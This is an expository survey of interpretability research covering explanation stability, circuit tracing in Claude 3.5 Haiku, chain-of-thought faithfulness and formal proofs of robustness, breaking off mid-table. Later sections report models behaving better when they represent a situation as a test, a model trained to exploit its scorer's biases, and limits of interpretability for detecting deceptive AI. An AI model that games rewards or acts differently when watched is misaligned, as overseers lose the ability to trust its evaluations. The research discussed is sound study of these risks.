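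### How stable explanations are in practice

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) is the largest study of this question covered here. It examines global interpretations, which describe a whole model instead of one prediction, on tabular data such as bean measurements, word counts and gene activity. For classification and regression (predicting a number), it uses 13 data sets per task and 20 methods of ranking features.

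Some of the rankings came from readable models, such as the coefficients of linear models or the splits in a decision tree. Others came from combinations of trees, or from methods applied after training, including Shapley values, integrated gradients and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much accuracy the model loses. LIME was not tested.

For each combination, Gan and colleagues repeated the following steps 100 times:

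1. Split the data at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. Train the model from the beginning.
3. Rank the features and record the predictions on the test data.

They then compared the rankings across the repeats, mainly by the average overlap of the top ten features. The Jaccard overlap and a measure based on the order of pairs of features were also available. They measured the stability of predictions by how often each case received the same answer.

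The rankings were often unstable, and generally less stable than the predictions. On a data set of DNA sequences, permutation importance applied to a random forest had a stability score over 0.9, while every other method scored below 0.3. Stability also depended on the data set. Logistic ridge regression, a linear classifier, scored 0.806 on tumour data and 0.224 on the DNA data. On average, random forests and their permutation scores were the most stable, so simpler models were not always more stable. Shapley values and methods for neural networks were the least stable.

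Within a data set, the more accurate methods did not generally have more stable rankings. Accuracy and stability had a statistically significant relation in only two of the 13 data sets for classification and two for regression. No method gave significantly more stable rankings on the data sets where it was more accurate. On a wine data set, for example, accuracy was moderate, at about 0.5, but most methods had a stability of about 0.9.

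The study also covered clustering, which sorts cases into groups without known answers, and methods that compress data into fewer dimensions. Groupings were more stable than feature rankings, but a stable grouping could still be wrong. On data about bee species, one method scored 0.993 for stability but 0.472 for agreement with the true species.

Gan and colleagues describe stability as a prerequisite for reliability, by which they mean similarity to the true interpretation. They recommend reporting stability alongside accuracy. This seems right, though three features of the study limit what one can conclude from the scores.

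First, every repeat retrains the model, so the scores combine noise from the explainer with real changes in the model. A linear model's ranking is just the order of its coefficients, which involves no sampling, so the score of 0.224 on the DNA data must come from changes in the fitted model. The scores for Shapley values can reflect both causes, because programs often estimate these values from samples. Running the explainer several times on each trained model would show how much of the variation comes from the explainer.

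Second, the overlap scores are not corrected for chance. For two random rankings of $p$ features, the expected average overlap of the top ten is about $5.5/p$. This is 0.42 for the wine data, which have 13 features, and 0.0004 for the tumour data, which have 13,244. A score of 0.806 is therefore more impressive on the tumour data than it would be on the wine data. One of the regression data sets has only seven features, so its top ten always includes all of them. This may partly explain why rankings seemed more stable in regression than in classification.

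Third, the lack of a significant relation between a method's accuracy and its stability does not prove that none exists. Each method had only 13 data sets per task, the results varied widely, and in regression all the fitted relations were positive. The evidence is still good enough to reject high accuracy as a substitute for checking an explanation, and underspecification is an obvious reason why accuracy might not help.

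### When methods disagree

Gan and colleagues also compared the rankings that different methods produced from the same training data. In classification, the average overlap between most pairs of methods was only 0.2 to 0.3. Two linear models, a support vector machine and logistic ridge regression, made the same prediction in 91.7% of cases, but their rankings had an overlap of 0.34. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. Someone who applies two methods may not know which to believe.

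Part of the disagreement in this study comes from comparing different models, which may depend on different features. Methods applied to the same model tended to agree more. On neural networks, for example, Shapley values and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation had an overlap of 0.6.

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same model because they measure different things. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 10 points for each missed payment, and the average applicant has missed one. For an applicant who has also missed one, the gradient is −10, because another missed payment would lower her score by 10 points. SHAP gives the same feature a value of zero, because her number of missed payments is average and so doesn't move her score away from the average. Both are right, and the lender should use the gradient to find out what another missed payment would do and SHAP to find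 out why her score differs from the average.

If two methods meant to answer the same question disagree, it is better to find a feature they rank differently, change it in real inputs and measure the effect on the output than to take a vote among several methods. Methods built on similar calculations may share the same error.

Explanation methods may also disagree less on simpler models, though they can still disagree. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) cites work by Markus and colleagues in which methods disagreed less as the number of features fell. It also notes that two methods intended to measure the same thing gave noticeably different results even on a small linear model.

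### Checking one uncertain model with another

Someone might object that using an explanation to check a model only moves the problem. LIME explains a complicated model with a simpler one, which may itself be wrong. If a reviewer checks that explanation with a second explainer, she needs a reason to believe the second one as well. Leblanc argues that people can verify an explanation of an opaque model only through other approximations, so they must either trust it blindly or support it with further explanations that have the same weakness.

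His own answer is to explain models that people can also inspect. If an explainer lists income as lowering an applicant's score, and the model is a short formula, the reviewer can check this against the formula. The explanation is still useful because a formula doesn't directly show which features matter most for a given applicant. This works well where a simple model is accurate enough, but it doesn't help with a large neural network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* adds that even a model described as readable needs checking. Researchers had treated attention, a part of many language models that weights the words in a text, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights were faithful.

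Another reply is to accept imperfect faithfulness. An explanation that matched a model exactly would be as complicated as the model, so any useful explanation leaves something out. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that researchers should stop looking for single counterexamples, which they will always find, and instead measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. This is sensible, but the paper leaves open how to measure faithfulness, so the regress could return when someone has to justify the measure.

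The most convincing reply is that the regress can end with the model itself, because checking an explanation doesn't require a second explainer. An explanation implies that certain changes to the input will change the output, and anyone who can run the model can make those changes and see whether the output changes. Leblanc mentions that a fast way of computing SHAP scores for decision trees can give a nonzero score to a feature with no influence on the model. A reviewer could catch this by varying that feature over its whole range, at various values of the other features, and finding that the output never changes.

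Such a test covers only the changes the reviewer tries, and edits can mislead her, as they can in a search for shortcuts. But these are ordinary limits of an experiment, and she can reduce them by testing more cases. In the lender's case, she could replace the postcode on each of a few hundred real applications with another where similar applicants live, and count how many decisions change.

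## Testing the mechanism inside a language model

A lender can test an explanation by replacing the postcodes on real applications, because a postcode is a separate piece of the input. When a language model invents a fact, a reviewer may not be able to find the cause by swapping words in the question. Researchers can instead look for the cause by editing the model's activations and checking whether the answer changes as they predicted.

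### From an active part to a cause

As with a probe's findings, the fact that a part is active does not show that it helps to produce the answer. Researchers therefore propose a circuit, which is a set of internal parts that together do a job, and test it:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record which parts are active.
2. State what each part represents and which other parts it affects.
3. Predict how weakening or replacing one part will change the output, and what should stay the same.
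4. Make the change in the model and compare the result with the prediction.
5. Repeat on prompts that played no role in designing the circuit.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The proposed circuit leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. If this is right, weakening the parts that represent Dallas should make the model name a different capital, and it did name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the parts that represent Texas with those for California, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

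The replacement is the more convincing test, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin" but very few would make it say "Sacramento". The researchers also labelled and grouped the parts before they measured any effects. The circuit was still incomplete, because the model had a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

### How circuit tracing finds the parts

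*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind these experiments. A single unit of a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active units explains little. The method therefore trains a replacement model, whose units are easier to label. Anthropic's researchers call these units "features", but "internal features" is clearer because the units are not features of an input, such as an income or a word.

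A language model has attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. The replacement model imitates only the MLP layers. If $a^k$ lists how active the internal features of layer $k$ are, and the matrices $W$ contain learned weights, the imitation of layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the real layer's output, plus a penalty for using many internal features at once. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word or word fragment.

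To study one prompt, researchers add back whatever the replacement failed to reproduce and keep the original model's attention fixed. The output then matches the original exactly, but the corrections guarantee this, so the match is not evidence for the circuit. They then draw a graph in which the direct effect of internal feature $s$ on internal feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

or the activity of $s$ multiplied by the strength of its connection to $t$. After removing minor connections and grouping similar internal features by hand, they have a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by intervening in that model.

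### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". The graph suggests that the model calculates the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel:

1. Some internal features respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and others to the approximate sizes of the two numbers.
2. The last digits activate an internal feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which in turn activates one for "the sum ends in 5".
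3. The approximate sizes activate an internal feature for "the sum is near 92".
4. Together these favour 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of internal features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The evidence that the pathways are largely separate is stronger, because suppressing the approximate sizes did not affect the last-digit pathway.

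The circuit also passed a test on a very different kind of text, a citation of volume 36 of a journal. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The internal feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active here. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

The circuit implies that a wrong sum should usually take one of two forms. If the size estimate is more than 5 away from the true sum, the nearest number with the right last digit is wrong by 10 or more. For example, if the true sum is 95, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. If the last-digit pathway fails, the answer should be about the right size but end in the wrong digit.

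Anyone who needs to know how often the model makes mistakes on sums of two numbers below 100 can run all 10,000 of them, and the circuit doesn't provide that figure. It is more useful as a reason for caution about longer numbers. An approximate size and a last digit can't determine a six-digit sum, so the model would need additional pathways, and an accountant should not assume that good results on short sums will carry over.

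### Why a familiar name can lead to a false answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer for Michael Batkin because it has no record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues compared the graphs for the two questions and found a group of internal "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user. Unfamiliar names make these features more active. A familiar name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model answer.

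Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

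The mechanism helps explain a false answer that the model gave without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated several of the "known" features, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without intervention, when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the study.

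The mechanism therefore seems to respond partly to whether a name is familiar, not only to whether the model can supply the requested fact. If so, false answers should be most common for obscure facts about famous people. A developer could test this by asking for well-known and obscure facts about both famous and little-known people, and comparing the rates of false answers in the four groups. The Karpathy case alone can't establish those rates, but it suggests that a test made up mostly of well-known facts would overestimate the model's reliability for users who ask about obscure ones.

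### What the replacement model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate depends on their own judgement and choice of prompts, so it does not mean the method explains a quarter of what the model does. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

| What the graph omits | A case where this matters |
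|---|---|
| Why attention moves information from one word to another | Asked when World War II ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph showed an internal feature marking B as correct, but not how the model had identified it. |
| Anything the internal features fail to reproduce | In a request for malicious software written in scrambled letters, almost everything on the scrambled words was unexplained error. |
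| Internal features that are inactive because others suppress them | The "can't answer" group is quiet when the model answers a question, so the researchers found its role by comparing two prompts. |

The gaps are also large when the replacement model runs without corrections. Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. They excluded words that the original got wrong and the easiest words, which it predicted with at least 80% confidence. This figure does not cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose replacement had a larger average error in reproducing the MLP layers, about 22% compared with 11.5% for the small model.

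A replacement could give the right output every time and still use a different mechanism from the original model. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the type of replacement used here in a toy model whose real circuit is known. The replacement rewrote a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations. It reproduced the toy model's behaviour but hid the intermediate steps, which the penalty for using many internal features can encourage. The work was a one-week project, and its evidence for real language models is preliminary. If the same thing happens in real models, a reviewer could overlook an intermediate step that fails under new conditions.

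Interventions in the original model partly protect against this, but they test the graph only roughly. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of internal features together and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The replacement model's predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but much worse after many layers.

### Whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts

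Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness can apply to whether an explanation stays stable when the prompt changes. A circuit can be correct for one prompt and still lack this robustness.

One reason is that different internal features may do the same job in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no internal feature that was active on all of them. The problem tended to get worse in larger replacement models, because each feature was more specialised. If a researcher found a "say during" feature on one prompt and weakened it on another prompt where a different feature was active, they would see no effect.

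A model may also use several pathways at once and rely on them to different degrees in different prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, it sometimes activates candidates for the last word of the second line, such as "rabbit", before starting that line. Lindsey and colleagues found these candidates in only about half the poems they examined. When they inserted a planned word of their own, "rabbit" or "green", into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the mechanism extends beyond one poem, but it often does not determine the ending.

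Researchers can measure how well a circuit carries over to new prompts much as they measure accuracy. Suppose they settle on a circuit, then draw 200 new prompts at random from the conditions of use and predict from the circuit how an intervention will change each answer. If 140 predictions are right, the circuit gives correct predictions for about 70% of prompts, with the same margin of 9.6 points as a test of 200 images. As with edits to images, they should compare the results with those of random changes of a similar size. Ruling out every exception would again take a proof, in this case one based on the circuit.

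Circuits may also differ between models. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the circuit-tracing work. This makes it less likely that the method works only when one company uses it. But the replications don't show that a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku also exists in a later model, so developers would have to repeat the tests after each major update.

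Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for something more general than a circuit for one prompt. They argue that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it uses for many kinds of reasoning. To find them, they estimate how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the current word and all later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

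$$J_\ell=E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the text. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's final step gives a list of words that the activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of sparse combinations of these word representations the J-space.

If many tasks use the J-space, suppressing it should impair all of them while leaving other abilities alone. The paper reports that after suppression the model still spoke fluently and made simple inferences, but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Anthropic's summary goes further, claiming that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". In Anthropic's example, the model can use an active representation of "France" to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Shared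 representations like this should carry over between prompts better than a "say during" feature, though they are mainly limited to concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment.

The same study found that the J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety evaluations, and that removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. If a model behaves better when its activations represent the situation as a test, its test score may overestimate its reliability in use. Adding more test cases would not correct this, because they would all differ from real use in the same way.

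### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Anyone can read these steps without a replacement model, but they may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph instead showed the parallel estimates of the sum's size and last digit. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The model gave this explanation after answering, so a stricter test needs reasoning written before the answer.

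The researchers gave the model two calculations: the square root of 0.64, which it can find, and the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The cosine problem then required multiplying the result by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 as the answer. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine. The graph indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. This led to a prediction about robustness, which the researchers tested by changing the suggested answers. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested, while on the square root it always reached the correct result.

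In this case the circuit revealed a weakness that the written steps hid. However, the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find when they chose the problems, and the graph didn't show why the model used the suggestion.

Larger studies use a simpler test that doesn't examine activations. Researchers add a cue to a question, such as a suggested answer, find the cases where it influences the model's answer, and count how often the written reasoning acknowledges that influence. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, did this with multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the cue's influence in 59% of the cases where it was influenced, compared with 7% for the corresponding non-reasoning model.

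The acknowledgement rate affects how much a reader can learn from a chain of thought that doesn't mention the cue. Suppose a cue determines 20% of a model's answers, and the model never mentions it when explaining the others. If the model acknowledges the cue 59% of the time when it determines the answer, the cue still determines about 9% of the answers whose reasoning doesn't mention it. If the rate is 7%, that share rises to about 19%, so the reader learns almost nothing from the lack of a mention.

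Chua and Evans point out that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that their cues were all attempts to make the model agree with a suggestion, and describes a later study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A shortcut in a set of test questions is, in effect, a helpful hint. Even a model that usually acknowledges harmful hints may therefore get the right answer from a shortcut while its reasoning presents an ordinary solution, and its accuracy may then fall when the shortcut is absent.

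Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it in standard benchmarks, for example by asking pairs of questions that can't both be answered "yes". If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, at least one answer is wrong. If it also changes its line of argument to support "yes" each time, its stated reasons probably didn't determine the answer. This check is easy to apply because a reviewer doesn't need to know the rivers' lengths. Reasoning models were generally more faithful in this study, but not entirely.

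Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased the steps. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, it probably didn't depend on that step. The paper concludes from earlier work that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a rate measured on exam questions may not hold for medical advice. It also distinguishes faithfulness from how easily someone can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. Reasoning can seem faithful and still omit an important factor, and how often this happens differs sharply between model families.

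### Whether these methods can provide dependable assurance

One reason to expect assurance from internal methods is that a sufficiently capable model could pass tests that look only at outputs by giving answers that please its evaluators while pursuing some other aim. Disguising its internal processing would presumably be harder. Lindsey and colleagues found encouraging evidence in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers. An internal feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing a group of related features reduced the probability of one biased behaviour, adding an unrequested verse to a poem, from about 48% to 12%. The mechanism helped explain behaviour across many prompts, though the researchers knew what they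 were looking for.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the guide to activation patching, once believed that this approach could lead to highly reliable safeguards. He now rejects that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He agrees that output tests have fundamental weaknesses, but thinks interpretability has equally fundamental ones. Its tools introduce errors and miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring progress. A model may also contain a long tail of untidy rules that no simple circuit describes. Above all, finding a deceptive mechanism is much easier than proving that none exists. Robert Wiblin, introducing a podcast episode with Nanda, reports that Nanda believes the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

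Commenters on Nanda's post suggested a way to avoid having to prove that a model has no deceptive mechanism. If researchers understood 99.9% of the model, they could run only that part and leave out any deceptive mechanism in the rest. This is still far off, since the small replacement model agreed with the original only 50% of the time. Small differences would also accumulate. A replacement that chose the same word as the original 99.9% of the time, independently at each step, would reproduce a 1,000-word answer exactly only 37% of the time. Another commenter doubted that any existing explanation accounts for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addresses.

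A better reply is that looking inside models is worthwhile because companies put great effort into making a chatbot's outputs seem friendly. The outputs may therefore become less informative about its behaviour elsewhere, while its internal processing is under less direct pressure. If so, internal evidence is valuable, but it is still incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their present method finds no problems, concern about a dangerous model should fall only very modestly. For instance, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful mechanism, and a search would detect it a quarter of the time and never give a false alarm. Finding nothing would reduce the chance only to about 7.7%.

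Nanda writes about deception by systems far more capable than people, where one missed failure could be catastrophic. But a random sample of answers is usually enough for someone who only wants to know how often a language model answers customers correctly. A circuit can still help this person choose what else to test, such as obscure facts about famous people in the Karpathy case.

He recommends using interpretability as one layer among several imperfect checks. A probe that takes little compute might run on every output, and the outputs it flags would go to a slower test. The benefit depends on whether the checks miss different failures. If two checks each miss 20% of failures independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% still do. A developer can find out which case is closer by planting known faults and counting how many both checks miss.

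## Proving that a prediction or an accuracy level will hold

Tests that use random samples or planted faults leave some chance that an untested case would have failed. A proof removes that chance for every case in a stated set. Researchers have developed two kinds of proof that use an account of how a model works. One shows that a single prediction will stay the same as long as certain features do, which concerns robustness. The other shows that a model's accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs is at least some figure, which concerns reliability.

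### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Suppose that a lender's rule approves an application if the applicant has a high income and no past default, or if there is a guarantor. One applicant has a high income, no default and no guarantor. As long as her income and clean record stay as they are, the rule approves her with or without a guarantor. Neither is enough alone, because a past default would lead to refusal despite her income, and a low income would do so despite her record. Her income and clean record together are therefore a sufficient reason, which is a smallest set of features that, once fixed, keeps the prediction the same whatever the others do. In symbols, a set $S$ is sufficient for the prediction on input $x$ if

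$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } x'_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S$$

and "smallest" means that this stops being true if any feature leaves the set.

A contrastive reason is a smallest set of features that, if changed, can alter the prediction while the other features stay fixed. For this applicant, income is one contrastive reason and the default record is another. The guarantor isn't part of either kind of reason, because gaining a guarantor can't turn an approval into a refusal.

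A second applicant has a high income, no default and a guarantor:

| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Without a guarantor | Income and default record | Income; default record |
| With a guarantor | Income and default record; guarantor | Income and guarantor; default record and guarantor |

The second applicant has two sufficient reasons of different sizes. Both are "smallest" in the sense that removing any feature would make them insufficient, but finding the one with the fewest features usually takes much more computation.

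In the table, every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason for the same applicant. This is always true, because if the two sets had no feature in common, one could fix the first and change the second, and the prediction would have to both stay the same and change. The sufficient reasons are also the smallest sets that include at least one feature from every contrastive reason, and vice versa. This relation, called duality, allows either list to be worked out from the other.

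*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a version of duality that covers a whole model instead of one applicant. Under its rule, the lender approves anyone who has a guarantor and refuses anyone who has a low income and no guarantor. Each condition that guarantees approval contradicts each condition that guarantees refusal on at least one feature. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) gives the version for single predictions. Duality is useful in practice because contrastive reasons tend to be easier to find. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding them first and then combining them is often faster than searching directly for the sufficient reason with the fewest features.

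A sufficient reason can also prove that a model uses a shortcut, which a heat map can only suggest. If a sufficient reason for a pneumonia prediction contained only the pixels of a printed ward label, the classifier would report pneumonia whatever the lungs looked like.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose change can alter the prediction, show how many features must change. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that a contrastive reason with three features corresponds to a nearby input that differs in those features and gets a different prediction. The first loan applicant is one change away from refusal and the second is two changes away, so the second decision is more robust by this measure.

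A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000", also describes a nearby input with a different prediction. The search method Wachter and colleagues used for counterfactuals can also find adversarial examples, which they described as counterfactuals "by a different name". In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) agree that the two are formally equivalent, but say they differ in what the features mean to people, since an income is meaningful to an applicant but a single pixel isn't. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which common methods for producing the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their results can be.

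Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ even when the same search finds both. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. He imagines a classifier that is right about every input. It would have no adversarial examples, but one could still find the nearest "9" to a given "3", which would be a counterfactual. A second, smaller difference is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original, because otherwise it might include an unnecessary change, such as a change of gender, that looks like a cause of the decision.

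Freiesleben's first distinction matters for proofs of robustness. If a loan applicant's income falls, refusing the loan may be right, but if she gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, the model has made a mistake. Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example as the closest input with a different prediction, regardless of the right answer. A proof that no such input exists within some distance is therefore reassuring only if the right answer stays the same over that distance, which somebody has to judge separately.

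### Proving sufficient reasons for neural networks

The loan rule has only eight possible inputs, but pixel values can vary continuously, so nobody can check every version of an image. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, instead use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a statement about all the inputs in a region or to find an exception. They limit how much each pixel may change, for instance to 5% of its range, and then proceed as follows:

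1. Rank the pixels by how much the model's confidence changes when each is altered, and start with the least influential.
2. Ask the verifier whether the prediction stays the same under every allowed change to this pixel and to all the pixels already set aside.
3. If so, set this pixel aside too.
4. If not, keep it in the explanation, and save the exception that the verifier found as a counterfactual.
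5. Continue until every pixel has been considered.

The pixels that remain are a sufficient reason within the chosen limit. The order affects how many remain. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 181 pixels with this ranking and 294 with a random order.

Calculation time is the main obstacle. The table shows averages for changes of up to 3%:

| Network | Type of check | Time per explanation |
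|---|---|---|
| Digits, two hidden layers of 10 units | Complete | 2.7 minutes |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 30 units | Complete | 10 minutes |
| Digits, small convolutional network | Complete | 83 minutes |
| Road signs, small convolutional network | Complete | 3.6 hours |
| Digits, 50,960 ReLU units | Incomplete | 31 minutes |
| Road signs, 106,416 ReLU units | Incomplete | 2.4 hours |

(A ReLU unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The last two rows come from a different computer, so the times are only roughly comparable.) An incomplete check never certifies a change that could alter the prediction, but it may fail to certify a harmless one. The explanation is then still valid but includes more pixels than necessary. For changes of up to 5% on the digits, incomplete checks gave explanations of 331 pixels on average instead of 181.

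Wu and colleagues compare their method, VeriX, with Anchors, which selects patches of an image that it estimates to be almost enough for the prediction. When they combined each Anchors explanation with 1,000 other images, the prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations. They list VeriX at 100%, but the two figures aren't comparable because replacing the background with another image is a much larger change than the 5% for which VeriX provides a proof.

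The choice of limit also affects what an explanation means. For one picture of a zero, no change within a 1% limit can alter the prediction, so every pixel is irrelevant and the explanation is empty. This is the best possible result for robustness. If complete checks leave any pixels in the explanation, the verifier has found changes within the limit that alter the prediction, which proves that the prediction is not robust to changes of that size over the whole image.

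A VeriX proof requires the pixels in the explanation to keep their exact values, which undermines one of Wu and colleagues' conclusions. They applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway, using pictures from a camera on the wing. Because the explanations allowed the other pixels to change by 5%, Wu and colleagues suggest that modest changes, such as a difference in brightness due to the weather, would not compromise taxiing. But a change in the weather would also affect the pixels in the explanation.

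### Larger networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the verifier's work by building a much smaller network, designed so that any sufficient reason for its prediction is provably sufficient for the original network too. The verifier can then run mostly on the smaller network.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, set aside many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately isn't enough for this, as the loan applicant with a guarantor illustrates. Changing her income alone leaves the approval in place, and so does removing the guarantor alone, but changing both leads to refusal. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore calculate a limit on the combined effect of a set $A$ of pixels. Let $b_i$ be an upper bound on how far rival class $i$ is ahead of the predicted class in the original image (negative if it is behind), and $c_{ij}$ the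 most that an allowed change to pixel $j$ could help that rival. Setting aside the whole set is safe if

$$\max_i\Bigl(b_i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij}\Bigr)\le 0$$

For example, suppose the only rival is behind by 0.5 and four pixels could narrow the gap by 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. The first three add up to 0.45, so they are safe to set aside together. The fourth would bring the total to 0.75, so the method would keep it. It then repeats the calculation with the resulting tighter limits.

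On a convolutional network for road signs, this took 7.4 seconds per explanation, compared with 185 seconds for VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX. The explanations were also slightly smaller, at 322 pixels instead of 338. Boumazouza and colleagues describe their explanations as consistently smaller, but on one of the four networks in their main comparison they were larger (333 pixels instead of 313), though still about ten times faster to compute. They also report what they believe to be the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a type of network in which some connections skip layers. They used ResNet-2B, which classifies small colour photographs. The bounds become looser in deeper networks, so explanations there may include many unnecessary pixels. These networks are much larger than the one with 20 hidden units that VeriX could explain in under three minutes, but still far smaller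 than a modern language model.

### Using a mechanism to prove accuracy

A proof about one prediction doesn't show how often a model is right. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out to prove a minimum accuracy over a whole distribution $D$ of inputs $t$ with correct answers $l$:

$$E_{(l,t)\sim D}\bigl[f(l,M(t))\bigr]\ge b$$

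Here $f$ is 1 if the model $M$ gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, so the left-hand side is reliability in the simple sense of expected correctness. The proof has two parts. A general argument shows that a certain calculation on a model's weights never gives a result above the model's true accuracy. Running that calculation on a particular model then gives the bound $b$.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers, each equally likely to be any value from 0 to 63. The transformers were trained with different random seeds, and each had one attention layer and no MLP layers. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

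One model, studied in detail, had a simple mechanism. It gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The positions of the numbers hardly matter. Measurements on the other models confirmed that they worked in the same way. The mechanism made shorter proofs possible:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
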